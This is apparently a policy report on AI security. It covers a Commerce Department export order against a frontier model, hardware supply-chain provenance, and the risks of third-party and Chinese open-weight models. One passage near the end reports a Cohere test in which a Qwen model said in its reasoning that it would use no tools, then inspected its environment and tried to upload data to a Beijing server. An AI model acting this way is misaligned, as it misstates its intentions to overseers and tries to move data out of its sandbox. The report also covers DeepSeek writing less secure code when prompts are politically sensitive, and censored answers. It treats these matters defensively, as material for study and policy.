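A company that releases controlled technology to a foreign person inside the United States makes a deemed export to the country where that person most recently became a citizen or permanent resident. If a company needs a license to send certain chip designs to China, it also needs one to show them to a Chinese citizen in California on a work visa. If that person has since become a Canadian citizen, the release counts as an export to Canada, which may not require a license.

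Lutnick used an "is-informed" letter, a notice to a single company like the one Nvidia received in 2022. The Commerce Department regularly uses such letters to stop chip sales to particular customers in China. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* calls this letter's breadth unprecedented because it covered all foreigners everywhere.

Lutnick cited two authorities. Section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act lets the department set interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. Section 744.22(b) of the export regulations lets it require a license when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence services in certain countries, including China and Russia. The second authority is an odd basis for cutting off a user in Canada. According to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to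 Fable an Export?*, Lutnick also did not explain in his letter which uses by military intelligence concerned the department.

The harder legal question is whether a company exports a model when it answers a foreigner's prompt. The weights stay on the company's servers, and the user receives only text. In three published opinions between 2009 and 2014, the Commerce Department advised that remote use of software is not an export if the company doesn't transfer the underlying technology. The House passed a bill in January 2026 to extend export controls to remote access, which would have been unnecessary if the department already had that power. Under department rules, merely potential access to technology is also not a release.

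The government has two plausible replies. Rozenshtein suggests that some of a model's answers could themselves count as controlled technology, for instance if they contained information necessary to use equipment for cyberattacks. But Lutnick's letter covered the models as a whole, including answers about cooking. The government could also argue that distillation makes access equivalent to release, since a user with enough answers can rebuild part of the model. *Is Access to Fable an Export?* compares this with software sold in a form that only machines can easily read. A skilled engineer can sometimes recover the original code, but export rules do not treat giving the software to a foreigner in the United States as a deemed export.

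The order therefore had a stronger legal basis for employees who could open the weight files than for customers who could only ask the model questions. Legion LegalTech, a customer with staff in Canada, sued on June 23 to overturn it. Because Lutnick withdrew the controls a week later, a court may never need to decide the issue, and the department could use the same legal theory again.

The theory would also affect distillation. Osmonbekov (2026) reported in late June that existing export controls do not cover unauthorized distillation at scale. If remote access were an export, a Chinese company that used false accounts to distill a controlled model would be obtaining exports without a license. The government would gain strong legal grounds to act against distillers, but every developer with foreign customers could need government permission to serve them.

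### What the five senators objected to

Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Commerce Department's export control bureau, defended the order before a House committee in July. He said the department had based it on its own evaluation of the risks and had not needed formal approval from the State, Defense or Energy Departments, which do review license applications. When a congressman asked what would make the next company cooperate voluntarily, Kessler answered that companies now knew the bureau had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models", according to S&P Global (2026). His remark gave developers a strong reason to share powerful models with the government before release, which a June executive order lets them do voluntarily up to 30 days in advance.

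On August 3, five Democratic senators (Kirsten Gillibrand, Adam Schiff, Mark Warner, Christopher Coons and Mark Kelly) wrote to six senior officials, including Lutnick and Secretary of State Marco Rubio. They accepted that the administration might have been responding to a real danger, but objected that it had acted on an undisclosed concern, issued an immediate order and negotiated out of public view for eighteen days. They asked for answers within 30 days in the letter, which Schiff's office published.

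Answers to several of the nine questions would help any company that receives such an order. The senators asked how a company could present technical evidence and appeal, and how officials would tell an isolated bypass from a capability that creates unacceptable risk. They also asked what law allowed officials to request changes to a model informally while raising the possibility of export controls, and how officials recorded those requests. Such a request can have the force of an order without leaving a document for a court to review. The senators wanted Congress to write a public process into law. Anthropic had asked for something similar in its June statement, when it supported a government power to block unsafe models under a transparent procedure.

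### Security gained and trust lost

The June order improved security somewhat, though probably less than its scale suggests. Anthropic reported that every other model it tested on the flaws in Amazon's report, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could write the same demonstration of an attack. If that is right, a foreign attacker who lost Fable 5 could have done the same thing with a model that Washington does not control. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that finding, but it also reported that researchers at the Commerce Department's testing center considered its old and new safeguards extraordinarily strong. The lasting gains were the new classifier and the promises of earlier testing, and officials might have obtained both without a worldwide shutdown. The best argument against that view is Sacks's statement that the administration had already asked for a fix and failed to get one.

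The shutdown did block one other threat, distillation, while the model was offline. According to the September advisory, Moonshot AI extracted significant data from Fable 5 to train its Kimi K3 model. Fable 5 had been on sale for only three days before the order, so much of that extraction probably happened after July 1. Keeping the model offline would have prevented that later extraction, but it would also have cut off every legitimate customer. Acting against linked accounts and their resellers would lose far fewer sales, though some distillers might get through.

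There is little evidence that customers moved to Chinese models. The five senators noted that one Chinese AI company's share price roughly doubled after the June order, but that reflects investors' expectations, not customers' behavior. They also pointed to the company that OpenAI's models broke into in July, which had to use a Chinese model to investigate because the American ones refused too many of its requests. That customer turned to a Chinese model because of safeguards rather than the order. Anthropic's remedy could make such cases more common, since the company acknowledged that its new classifier more often blocks harmless requests during ordinary programming.

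Foreign governments and companies also learned that an American official could switch off a product they relied on, without warning. Rubio reportedly told US diplomats to play down talk of an American technology "kill switch", according to *AI #179 Part 2*, a newsletter by Zvi Mowshowitz. An ally worried about this can reduce its dependence without adopting a Chinese model, by keeping a second supplier or paying for a model of its own.

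Politico reported on September 24 that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from testers in Britain, one of the closest US intelligence partners, until the United States had reviewed the models. Reuters' *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026) relayed the Politico report, which cited a senior administration official and another person familiar with the matter. The stated aim was to make sure that American systems were secure before the companies shared them with partners.

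That aim is reasonable. A model that can find unknown flaws in American networks is dangerous in anyone's hands until someone fixes the flaws, and a spy inside an allied agency could pass on what it finds. But British testers have also made American models safer. The UK's AI Security Institute was among the organizations that together spent thousands of hours trying to break Fable 5's safeguards before its release. The White House reportedly made only a request, so the companies could lawfully have declined, although Kessler's remark about the government's tools would have given them reason to hesitate. The harm depends mostly on how long the American review takes. A delay of a few days would do little harm, but one that lasted until a model's release would leave British testers looking for weaknesses that customers and distillers could already exploit.

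## Tracing where hardware comes from

Officials who write about hardware often mix two questions: whether parts from a hostile country have entered American data centers, and whether American chips have reached a hostile country. In a July 2026 letter to Apple, for instance, senators told the company not to buy Chinese memory chips and also asked what technical information it had given a Chinese chipmaker. Hardware provenance mainly concerns the first question, which a company needs purchase and repair records to answer. The second question requires sales and disposal records. It covers chip smuggling, as in the Megaspeed case that Senator Tom Cotton asked the Commerce Department to investigate in a letter (Office of Senator Cotton, 2025).

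### The possible harms and the evidence for them

An attacker can tamper with a part on its way to the buyer, for example by adding a chip to a circuit board. An internal NSA document from 2010, which journalists published in 2014, describes how the agency intercepted shipments of network equipment, installed surveillance implants and sent the boxes on. In September 2024, thousands of pagers that Israel had packed with explosives blew up in Lebanon and Syria. They carried the brand of a Taiwanese company, which said a Hungarian firm had made them under license, so a buyer could not have learned from the label who built them.

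Public evidence that China has tampered with data center hardware is much weaker. Bloomberg Businessweek reported in 2018 that Chinese agents had hidden tiny chips on server boards from the American company Supermicro. Apple, Amazon and Supermicro denied it, and nobody has publicly produced an altered board.

A part can also contain a communication device that the buyer doesn't know about. Reuters reported in May 2025 that American experts had found undocumented ones, including cellular radios, in some Chinese solar inverters and batteries. Data centers use similar power equipment. The report relied on unnamed sources and did not establish that anyone had used the devices.

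Firmware, the software built into a part, runs underneath the operating system, so malicious firmware can survive a complete reinstallation of that system. There is good evidence of real attacks on firmware, but the maker's nationality is a poor guide to the risk. In June 2025, for example, CISA added a flaw in server-management firmware from AMI, an American company, to its catalog of flaws that attackers were already exploiting. The flaw let an attacker take control of a server without a password.

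The best-documented harm is a government cutting off parts, because governments do this openly. In October 2025, after the Dutch government took control of the Chinese-owned chipmaker Nexperia, China blocked exports from the company's Chinese operations, and Honda cut production in North America because it lacked cheap, simple chips. On June 22, 2026, China barred exports of dual-use (civilian and military) items to ten American companies, according to Xinhua's *China adds 10 U.S. entities to export control list* (2026). A ministry spokesperson called this a response to the Pentagon's addition of Chinese companies to its own list. The ten include drone makers and two rare-earth producers, but no AI developer.

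Akhter (2026), a data center attorney at Microsoft writing in a personal capacity, writes in *The True Cost of Cheap Chips* that parts "need not be compromised to create geopolitical leverage". A developer therefore has to ask both whether it can trust a part and whether it could replace it, and a part can pass one test and fail the other.

### One invented server

A provenance review starts with a hardware bill of materials, a list of every component with its maker, model and serial number. The developer then traces each component back through the tiers of suppliers. In the example below, tier 1 assembles the server, tier 2 makes the parts, tier 3 designs or sells the main chip inside each part, and tier 4 manufactures that chip.

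Suppose a developer tries to trace five kinds of part in one AI server. The table shows how many it can trace at each tier. All the figures are invented.

| Part | Number in server | Maker known (tier 2) | Chip company known (tier 3) | Chip factory known (tier 4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerators | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Memory modules | 32 | 32 | 24 | 16 |
| Management controller | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
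| Power supplies | 6 | 6 | 2 | 0 |
| Optical transceivers | 16 | 12 | 4 | 0 |
| Total | 63 | 59 | 39 | 24 |

The developer knows who assembled the server, so it can trace all 63 parts to tier 1. The share falls to 94 percent at tier 2, 62 percent at tier 3 and 38 percent at tier 4, because the developer has a contract only with the assembler. Companies further back have no obligation to the developer, and many treat their suppliers' names as trade secrets. A company could truthfully tell Congress that it knew the origin of 94 percent of its parts, meaning who made them, while knowing where fewer than half of the main chips came from.

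Accelerators, the chips that do most of a model's arithmetic, are the easiest to trace because few companies make them and each one is expensive. These companies build high-bandwidth memory into the same package, so the developer has to ask them which supplier's memory they used.

The ordinary memory modules are harder to trace. Eight of the 32 came from a distributor during a shortage, and their labels name the brand of the module but not the maker of its chips. Tom's Hardware's *Lawmakers want US government to ban memory chips from China* reported that Corsair and some other brands had used memory from the Chinese companies CXMT and Yangtze Memory Technologies (YMTC), while another brand, Patriot Memory, told the outlet it used no CXMT chips. A technician can often identify the maker in minutes, because modules usually carry a small data chip that records it. If this works for all eight,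 the share known at tier 3 rises from 62 to 75 percent. Someone could program a false name into that chip, so the technician should also check it against the markings on a few modules.

The management controller is a small separate computer on the server's main board. Administrators use it to remotely switch the server on, install firmware and watch the screen, even when the main processors are off. It is one of 63 parts, but an attacker who controlled it could control the whole server. The developer should therefore trace it first, and find out who wrote its firmware as well as who made the chip.

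A server's power supply contains a simple controller that could shut the server down, though it has no obvious way to read the model's weights. The building's batteries and cooling equipment may be a bigger concern if their makers can connect to them for maintenance.

Optical transceivers turn electrical signals into light and back, so servers can exchange data over fiber-optic cables. All the traffic on a link passes through them, although encryption would keep a compromised transceiver from reading it. In the example, four of the 16 transceivers came from an unlabeled box of spares during a repair, and the developer can't determine who made them. The cheapest remedy is to replace those four and keep better records of spares.

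A developer that rents its computing may have no bill of materials, because the cloud company owns the servers. The developer should tell a legislator what share of its computing it rents, and ask the cloud company for the same records it would keep for its own machines.

### Checking suppliers against the government's lists

Once the developer has names, it can compare them with two lists. Companies need a license to supply certain American goods and technology to the foreign organizations on the Commerce Department's Entity List. The Pentagon's list, required by Section 1260H of a 2021 defense law, names Chinese military companies that operate in the United States. CXMT, the world's fourth-largest maker of DRAM (a computer's working memory), has been on the Pentagon's list since January 2025, according to Evertiq's *CXMT sues Pentagon over ‘Chinese military company’ designation* (2026).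 YMTC is on both lists.

Neither list bars an American AI developer from buying a listed company's products. Stanciuc (2026), in *Why the US cannot stop Apple buying Chinese memory chips*, explained that Apple would need a license to give CXMT or YMTC the product information needed to build a customized part. But Apple can buy standard memory from either company off the shelf, because that doesn't require sharing such information. The Entity List was designed to control exports, so adding CXMT to it would not by itself stop imports of CXMT's chips.

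The lists matter more to companies that sell to the government. Since June 30, 2026, a law has generally barred the Pentagon from contracting with companies on its own list. From December 2027, another law will bar federal agencies from buying electronics for critical systems if those electronics contain CXMT or YMTC chips.

A supplier's absence from the Entity List is weak evidence that it is safe. Shepardson (2026) reports in *Trump’s Commerce chief Lutnick criticized over chip exports after Nvidia CEO resignation* that the Trump administration had held off on adding CXMT, DeepSeek and more than 100 other companies that officials had flagged as security risks. As of November 12, the Commerce Department had posted no additions since October 2025, the longest gap in more than a decade.

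A listing also does not prove that a part is dangerous. CXMT is suing the Pentagon to get off its list and argues that its chips follow an ordinary civilian standard, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's top DRAM maker CXMT sues Pentagon over its blacklisting*. If CXMT wins, the same chip would pass a check it fails today. The developer should record the date of each check and repeat it when the lists change.

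#### The FCC's list

The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which must authorize many electronic devices before anyone can sell them, keeps a third list, which does keep products out. On July 22, 2026, the FCC voted to bar sales of devices that contain key hardware from listed Chinese companies, according to CNA's *FCC votes to bar sales of devices with parts from Chinese firms* (2026). Its earlier restrictions had mainly covered equipment that those companies made themselves. *FCC votes to bar devices with components from Chinese firms* (Ma, 2026), in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, cited Chinese experts who called the change political and not based on evidence of a security problem.

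*The FCC Covered List* (Badgi, 2026) describes how the FCC has begun to list whole categories of foreign-made technology as well as named suppliers. A developer therefore has to check what a part is, where it was made and who supplied it.

The FCC voted in October to stop Chinese laboratories from testing American equipment, according to *FCC Votes to Block Chinese Labs from Testing U.S. Equipment* (Neenan, 2026). FCC tests mainly measure radio emissions, so a certificate from any laboratory does little to rule out tampering.

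### Contracts, inspection and firmware

A developer can get more information from its suppliers if it asks before it pays. A contract can require the assembler to name the maker of every part that runs firmware or carries data, give notice before substituting a part, and impose the same duties on its own suppliers. It can also forbid remote connections that the developer has not approved. A large order makes these terms easier to get, but a shortage makes them harder to get because the assembler can sell the same server to someone else.

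The developer can then check the paperwork by inspecting samples, for instance by X-raying circuit boards and comparing them with the maker's design. A developer with 10,000 servers like the one above would have 160,000 optical transceivers. If 5 percent of them were counterfeit, a random sample of 60 would have a 95 percent chance of including at least one counterfeit. If an intelligence service had altered a single transceiver, even a sample of 300 would have only about a 0.2 percent chance of including it. Inspection therefore works much better against careless or dishonest suppliers than against a spy who has chosen one target.

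Firmware signing protects every unit at once. The maker computes a short fingerprint of the firmware and signs the fingerprint with a secret key. The device uses a matching public key to check the signature and rejects firmware that fails. Attestation lets the developer check remotely what a server is running. As the server starts, each piece of software records the next one's fingerprint, and a protected chip stores the record. The chip signs the record with a key that never leaves the chip, and the developer compares the record with the expected fingerprints before loading any weights.

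A valid signature shows who approved the firmware, but a careless or hostile maker can sign bad code. In 2024 the security company Binarly found hundreds of device models that relied on test keys marked "DO NOT TRUST", including a key whose private half had leaked. Attestation also can't detect an added chip that leaves the firmware unchanged.

The review has to continue after installation, because technicians replace parts for as long as a server is in use. For each repair, the developer should record the technician, their employer, and the serial numbers of the parts installed and removed. The developer should destroy failed drives on site instead of returning them to the maker, because they may still hold copies of the weights. It should also record where its old accelerators go, since buyers could resell them to China. That record would help answer both of the questions that officials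 tend to mix.

### What the letters have asked

The April 2026 letters to nine AI companies did not cover hardware. The table lists the five main letters that did. All are about foreign parts or equipment, but only one went to companies that develop frontier models.

| Date | Recipient | Type of recipient | Main request |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 21, 2025 | Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon Web Services | AI developers, in their role as owners and users of subsea cables | Identify Chinese parts and all repair firms |
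| October 30, 2025 | Commerce Department | Agency | Investigate 14 sectors, including AI data centers |
| July 2026 | Commerce Department | Agency | Ban purchases of Chinese memory for data centers and other uses |
| July 2026 | Apple | Device maker that buys memory | Promise not to use CXMT or YMTC memory |
| November 12, 2026 | Commerce Department | Agency | Bar CXMT from the US market |

Google, Microsoft and Amazon rent computing to other AI developers, so they are also suppliers. They and Meta design some of their own AI chips, but none of the five letters went to a company whose main business is selling AI chips or servers.

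#### Subsea cables

The July 2025 letter published by the House Select Committee on the CCP (2025), also called the House Select Committee on China, is the best model for questions about data center hardware. Its three signatories each chaired a House committee or subcommittee. They wrote to these four companies because they are the dominant American investors in and owners of subsea cables, as the Senate Commerce Committee noted. According to the Select Committee's *Lawmakers Grill Tech Giants Over Chinese and Russian Links* (2025), the letter also followed press reports that entities with ties to China might be servicing Defense Department systems through Microsoft.

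The chairmen asked each company to name every cable system it had a stake in, any Chinese parts in that system, what those parts did and who supplied them. They also asked for a list of every firm that had built, repaired or maintained the cables since January 1, 2018, with any ties to the Chinese or Russian governments. Finally, they asked whether the company had ever detected or suspected tampering, whether it vetted contractors with physical access, and what contract language it used to enforce that.

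These questions call for names, dates and documents, so they are much harder to answer in generalities than the April 2026 ones. They also ask about past tampering, the kind of question that Grassley and Banks left out. The chairmen wrote that they were conducting an investigation and cited House rules, so a company should assume that the false-statements law applies to its answer.

However, the request for information about Chinese parts was too broad. It covered any component of Chinese origin "at any point in the system's infrastructure", and the companies had two weeks to reply. In a data center, that would include fans and screws. Legislators who adapt the letter could limit this request to parts that run firmware or carry data, and ask what share of those the company has traced to each supplier tier. A company that cannot trace them all in time could report the share it has traced so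 far and the date it expects to finish.

#### The request to investigate AI data centers

In October 2025, four House committee chairmen and a subcommittee chairman asked Lutnick to use the Commerce Department's power to restrict technology from foreign adversaries. In the letter, published by the House Select Committee on the CCP (2025), they listed 14 sectors for immediate attention and asked for a briefing by November 30.

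Under AI infrastructure, they named one company, the data center builder DayOne, and identified its parent as the Chinese company GDS. Several of the other sectors also supply data centers, including energy storage, industrial control systems, routers and cellular modules, which connect equipment to a phone network. An investigation of these sectors could therefore affect an AI developer that has no dealings with DayOne.

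The chairmen supported their request for an investigation with general evidence of Chinese cyberattacks and with the ownership of the companies they listed. They did not describe a flaw in any particular product. Their evidence is enough to justify an investigation, but it would be weak grounds for a ban.

#### Memory chips

The 2026 letters on memory respond to a shortage that AI helped cause. DRAM prices had roughly quadrupled since the previous fall, Akhter wrote in August, and Apple, Dell and HP were evaluating CXMT's chips. Apple sought the US government's approval to buy them (Constantin, 2026, *Apple wants US approval to buy chips from CXMT*).

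John Moolenaar, the Republican chairman of the House China committee, and George Whitesides, a Democrat, asked Lutnick in July to refuse. According to the House Select Committee on China's *Moolenaar, Whitesides to Secretary Lutnick* (2026), they wanted CXMT added to the Entity List and tighter restrictions on YMTC. They also wanted the administration to bar American companies from buying memory from any company on either government list for AI systems, data centers, critical infrastructure or federal computers. Of these measures, the ban would matter most to AI developers because it would cover parts they can now buy lawfully.

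Later that month, a bipartisan group of senators led by Banks and the Democrat Chuck Schumer wrote to Apple's chief executive, Tim Cook. They asked the company to commit by August 21 not to use CXMT or YMTC memory, even in devices for the Chinese market (Office of Senator Jim Banks, *Senators Warn Apple not to Buy Memory from Chinese Companies*, 2026). They also asked whether Apple had sought priority from American and South Korean memory makers. This question is useful for any company that cites the shortage, because the answer would show whether it has tried other suppliers.

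According to Stanciuc, Lutnick told The Wall Street Journal in August that the administration opposed the purchases and had told Apple so "plainly". Apple's chief operating officer said the company had "to look at all options". In his November letter, Cotton urged Lutnick to bar CXMT from the US market and deny it American technology.

The letters to Lutnick and Apple are mainly about dependence. Moolenaar and Whitesides warned that subsidized Chinese memory would drive other makers out of business, while the senators cited analysis that CXMT sometimes charges more than its competitors. Both could be right, since a company can charge high prices during a shortage and undercut its rivals afterward. But a ban based on low prices would need evidence that the chips are cheap or soon will be. Many of the senators who signed represent states where Micron and SK Hynix are building memory plants,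 which gives them a commercial reason to oppose CXMT but does not make the security argument wrong.

### The cost of doing without Chinese parts

A delay may matter more to an AI developer than a price difference. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a server costs $400,000, including $64,000 for memory, and that Chinese memory is 10 percent cheaper. Buying the Chinese memory would save $6,400, or 1.6 percent of the server's cost. If the developer has to wait 30 days for other memory while the rest of the server sits idle, and the server loses its value evenly over four years, the wait costs about $8,200. A ban would cost the developer fairly little if other suppliers could deliver on time, but much more if they could not.

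The supply problem is worse for optical transceivers. According to *FCC optics ban would hit US hyperscalers, Counterpoint says* (Stanciuc, 2026), some data centers need millions of the devices, and Chinese companies make two-thirds of the world's supply. To replace all of that supply, the other makers would have to triple their output. The American companies Coherent and Lumentum sell competing products but lack the scale to replace the Chinese suppliers, according to the Foundation for American Innovation, cited in *US lawmakers aim to keep China’s datacenter tech out* (Alper, 2026).

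In August, the FCC was drafting a ban on Chinese transceivers. The Information Technology Industry Council, which lobbies for technology companies, warned the commission that supply disruptions could slow data center construction. By mid-September, the transceivers had avoided the FCC's restrictions, according to *China optical transceivers avoid US FCC curbs* (Lee and Cheng, 2026).

Ten days later, two Republican and two Democratic senators introduced a narrower bill. It would keep transceivers from two Chinese companies, Innolight and Eoptolink, out of sensitive government systems and give the government five years to comply. Supporters say Beijing could use the devices to disrupt American AI and cloud services, but the supporters Alper quoted did not cite a case in which it had done so. The bill fits that evidence better than an immediate ban on private purchases would, because it protects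 the systems where a failure would do the most harm and gives other makers time to expand.

Developers can apply the same reasoning to their own purchases. They have good reason to pay more or wait longer for management controllers and network equipment from suppliers they can check, because a compromised part could expose a whole server or the traffic between servers. The risk of tampering is a weaker reason to reject Chinese memory, since a memory chip has no network connection of its own. Dependence on Chinese suppliers is still a concern, but a developer can reduce it by qualifying a second supplier and keeping spare modules in stock. Those steps would not address the lawmakers' larger worry that many companies buying Chinese memory at once could weaken other memory makers, since no single developer buys enough to prevent that.

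## Checking software, outside models and vendors

A developer's software comes from far more suppliers than its servers do, and many of those suppliers are volunteers who have no contract with the developer. A software dependency is anything from outside the developer that its systems need in order to run, or that shapes what those systems produce.

| Dependency | Example | How it could cause harm | Does a software bill of materials list it? |
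|---|---|---|---|
| Open-source packages | A library that loads training data | Someone takes over the project and adds malicious code | Usually |
| Build tools | The compiler that turns source code into a program | A compromised tool inserts code that the source doesn't contain | Seldom |
| Cloud services | Rented storage for model weights | The provider's staff or an intruder read the files | Seldom |
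| Training data | Web pages, or examples bought from a contractor | Someone plants text that changes the model's behavior | Only in newer formats |
| Other companies' models | The model inside a coding assistant | The model writes insecure code or sends data out | Only in newer formats |
| Contractors with accounts | A firm that grades the model's answers | Someone steals or misuses an account | No |

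### Making a software bill of materials

A software bill of materials lists the components of a program, usually in one of two standard formats, SPDX or CycloneDX. A tool can produce one in minutes by reading the file in which engineers name the packages they want, then following each package's dependencies until it reaches packages that have none. For each component, the tool records the supplier, name, version, what else depends on it and often a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint of the file.

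Engineers do not choose most of the components themselves. In a hypothetical system, engineers name 40 packages for the program that runs their model. Those packages need another 310, and the operating system contains 120 more. A list copied from the engineers' file would have 40 entries, while a scan of the finished system would find 470.

The list is most useful when someone announces a flaw. After researchers disclosed one in Log4j, a logging library, in December 2021, many companies spent weeks working out which of their systems contained the library. A company with a current list can search it for the library's name and version.

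A software bill of materials does not protect against a flaw that nobody has found yet. An attacker spent about two years winning the trust of the maintainer of XZ Utils, a common compression tool, and in early 2024 added a hidden way into computers that used it. A Microsoft engineer noticed only because logins were taking half a second longer than usual. Until then, a bill of materials would have listed the tool's correct name, version and hash.

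Attackers can also give a malicious package the same name as a trusted one. For five days in December 2022, people who installed a test version of PyTorch, which many AI developers use to train models, could receive a malicious package with the same name as one of PyTorch's own components. The package copied login keys and sent them to an outside server. To catch the swap, a company would have needed to record where each package came from and compare its hash with the real publisher's.

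Newer versions of both formats have fields for models and training data, but a company can fill them in only if it has the information. Stanford CRFM's *Alibaba Transparency Report* gave the Chinese company a zero for disclosure of how it acquires training data. A company that uses Alibaba's Qwen models can record the version and the hash, but has to leave much of the training data's origin blank.

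### The letters to Airbnb and Anysphere

Customers also may not know that a product contains another company's model. On March 19, 2026, Anysphere released Composer 2, a model for its coding tool Cursor, without naming the model it was built on. Within hours, an independent developer found an identifier in Cursor's traffic showing that the underlying model was Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model (one whose weights anyone can download) from Moonshot AI in Beijing. An Anysphere co-founder called the omission "a miss".

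On April 29, the day Grassley and Banks wrote to the nine AI companies, Representatives Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar wrote to the chief executives of Anysphere and Airbnb. Garbarino chairs the House Homeland Security Committee, and Moolenaar chairs the Select Committee on China. They announced a joint investigation, cited House rules and told both companies to preserve records. They asked for documents by May 13 and a briefing by May 20. They did not threaten a subpoena, so the companies could decline, but Section 1001 would apply to a false answer.

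The Airbnb letter, which the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) published, concerned the company's use of Qwen in customer service. Chief executive Brian Chesky had called Qwen "fast and cheap". The chairmen gave three worries about Chinese models: they censor and slant their answers, their safeguards are weak, and a company that reaches one through a remote service may expose its data to Chinese authorities. They asked Airbnb for:

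- a list of every Chinese model it used or was testing, with the version, the purpose and where the model ran
- the results of any security tests or audits of the weights, and internal discussions of any decision not to audit
- the path of any data sent to a model provider, including the location of each server
- internal comparisons with other models, and any assessment of the training data, including whether it came from distillation
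- communications with Chinese model providers
- the volume of customer data that Chinese models had handled, by month

The last request covers data "transmitted to or processed by" Chinese models, so a large total could mean that Airbnb had sent millions of messages to Alibaba, or that it had sent none and processed them all on its own machines. Airbnb should report the two amounts separately.

In the Anysphere letter, also published by the House Homeland Security Committee (2026), the chairmen added a concern about the theft of American capabilities through distillation. They noted that a coding tool may read a customer's security designs and trade secrets. They asked for the company's discussions about whether and when to disclose Kimi's role, its contracts with every firm that handled customers' code, and any search for hidden behavior in the model. They were also concerned about ordinary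 software packages, because AI coding tools can add them faster than people can review them. Cursor had announced a partnership that month to steer AI-written code toward vetted components.

These requests, like the questions about subsea cables, call for specifics, but some are too broad to answer well in two weeks. One covers all communications about any direct or indirect relationship with any company that a Chinese entity has "materially funded".

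#### The replies and the letter to DoorDash

Neither Airbnb nor Anysphere immediately responded when Jones (2026) reported the letters in *House committees probe Cursor parent, Airbnb over Chinese AI*. Airbnb has said that American models handle the vast majority of its AI activity. By July 31 the committees had held "productive discussions" with both companies, according to the House Homeland Security Committee's *Chairmen Garbarino, Moolenaar Continue Joint Investigation Into Security Risks* (2026). No written reply from either company appears to be public, so outsiders cannot tell whether they tested the Chinese models before using them.

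The chairmen next wrote to DoorDash, in a letter dated July 31 and published by the House Homeland Security Committee (2026). DoorDash had announced that its code-review system sent difficult tasks to an American model and simpler ones to Kimi K2.6. In the company's own tests, this system performed better and cost less than the one it replaced. HaystackID's *DoorDash AI inquiry turns model selection into a governance test* reports that a spokesperson said the company would engage with the committees on using American and open-weight models safely.

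In April the chairmen told Airbnb that companies adopting Chinese models were "importing an architecture designed to serve the Chinese state". But in July they acknowledged that running a model on machines the company chooses may reduce some data risks, and that evidence of distillation would not by itself show that a model contained malicious code.

They also asked better questions. They asked for the source and hash of each model. For every kind of security test DoorDash had not run, they asked whether the company had judged the test inapplicable, relied on someone else's test, accepted the risk or used another control.

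### The risks of Chinese open-weight models

Many companies now face the choice these three made. Chinese models accounted for 41 percent of downloads from the model-sharing platform Hugging Face in the year before March 2026, according to Cohere's *Concerning behavior from a popular open-weight AI model*. A frontier developer needs them less because it has its own models, but its contractors and the makers of its software tools may use them. The added risk depends on where the model runs, what systems and data it can access, and what people use it for.

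#### Data sent to a foreign server

A company that uses a model through its maker's website or app sends every prompt to the maker. In April 2025, South Korea's privacy regulator found that DeepSeek had transferred users' prompts to a company in Beijing without the users' consent. China's National Intelligence Law requires companies as well as citizens to assist state intelligence work, so anyone who sends sensitive text to a service in China risks exposing it to the Chinese government.

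A downloaded model cannot send prompts back to its developer by itself, because its weights are numbers in a file and cannot open a network connection. When a company runs the model on its own machines, the prompts stay there unless some other program sends them out. The AI researcher Nathan Lambert wrote, in a post quoted by Willison (2025), that "model weights alone cannot reveal anything to their creators".

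That reply is correct, but it has two limits. First, some model files contain program code as well as numbers, and that code can run when a company loads the file. A company can avoid this by accepting only formats that store numbers and refusing any extra code. Second, an agent (a model that can issue commands on a computer) can make that computer connect to another one, wherever the weights are stored.

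In October 2026 the Canadian AI company Cohere reported an attempt of this kind. It had asked Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, a new Alibaba model, to write a rule for detecting malicious downloads. The model wrote in its reasoning that it would use no tools, but then it listed the files in a temporary folder, checked which file-transfer programs the machine had, and tried to upload a short test string to an Alibaba storage server in Beijing. The upload failed because Cohere had sealed off the test environment.

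Constantin (2026) reported in *Cohere says Alibaba’s Qwen3.8 tried to upload a file to Beijing* that the behavior occurred in fewer than one call in 100,000, and that repeating the same prompt produced a normal rule. At that rate, up to 100 such calls a week could occur in a service that handles ten million agent steps a week. To study the cause, Cohere wrote the start of a network command and let the model finish it. When Cohere added the option that saves a download to disk, the share of completions with a web address rose from 4 to 92 percent. Critics objected that this steered the model toward the behavior. The objection is fair for the 92 percent figure, but Cohere said the original attempt happened without any such steering.

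Bot Mutiny's *Cohere* (2026) reports that researchers thought a side effect of training was a more likely explanation than espionage. Developers train agents on many practice tasks, and if Alibaba's tasks often saved files to its own cloud, the model could have learned to do the same. After Cohere released its records, one initial skeptic found strong evidence that Qwen can invent suspicious web addresses but none that Alibaba had planted a backdoor. Cohere sells competing models to governments and benefits if they distrust Chinese ones. AsiaOne's *Alibaba AI model secretly tried to reach Beijing server in test* (2026) noted that Alibaba was not immediately available for comment.

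Senators Maria Cantwell and Mike Rounds cited Cohere's test in their November 17 letter, published by the Senate Commerce Committee, with the caveat that it "does not establish deliberate malicious behavior". They want federal standards that limit what agents can reach and require continuous monitoring, and these remedies suit the evidence. A company that blocks all outbound connections except those on an approved list would stop such an upload whatever its cause, including one by an American model.

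#### Censorship in the answers

China's rules require AI services to reflect "socialist core values". In September 2025, the US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found that DeepSeek's models repeated inaccurate Chinese government narratives about four times as often as the American models it tested.

Testing a model in only one language can miss problems. In an experiment described by Willison (2024), Qwen 2 refused over 80 percent fewer sensitive questions when they were asked in Chinese instead of English. It also called Taiwan part of China in one answer and self-governed in another.

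Running a Chinese model locally doesn't remove its censorship, because training put it into the weights. The censorship is mainly an accuracy problem, and how much it matters depends on the job. A customer-service agent that arranges refunds will seldom be asked about Taiwan. An AI developer that used a Chinese model to write or grade training data would have more to worry about, since its own model could learn the same slant.

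#### Insecure code and weak safeguards

The security company CrowdStrike tested whether politically sensitive words affect the code that DeepSeek-R1 writes. Without such words, 19 percent of the model's answers had serious security flaws. The share rose to 27 percent when the prompt said the code was for an industrial control system in Tibet. CrowdStrike ran the downloaded model itself, so hosting the model locally does not remove the risk. The model's political training probably caused the effect by accident. Companies should review code from any model, since even the lower rate is too high to use the code unchecked.

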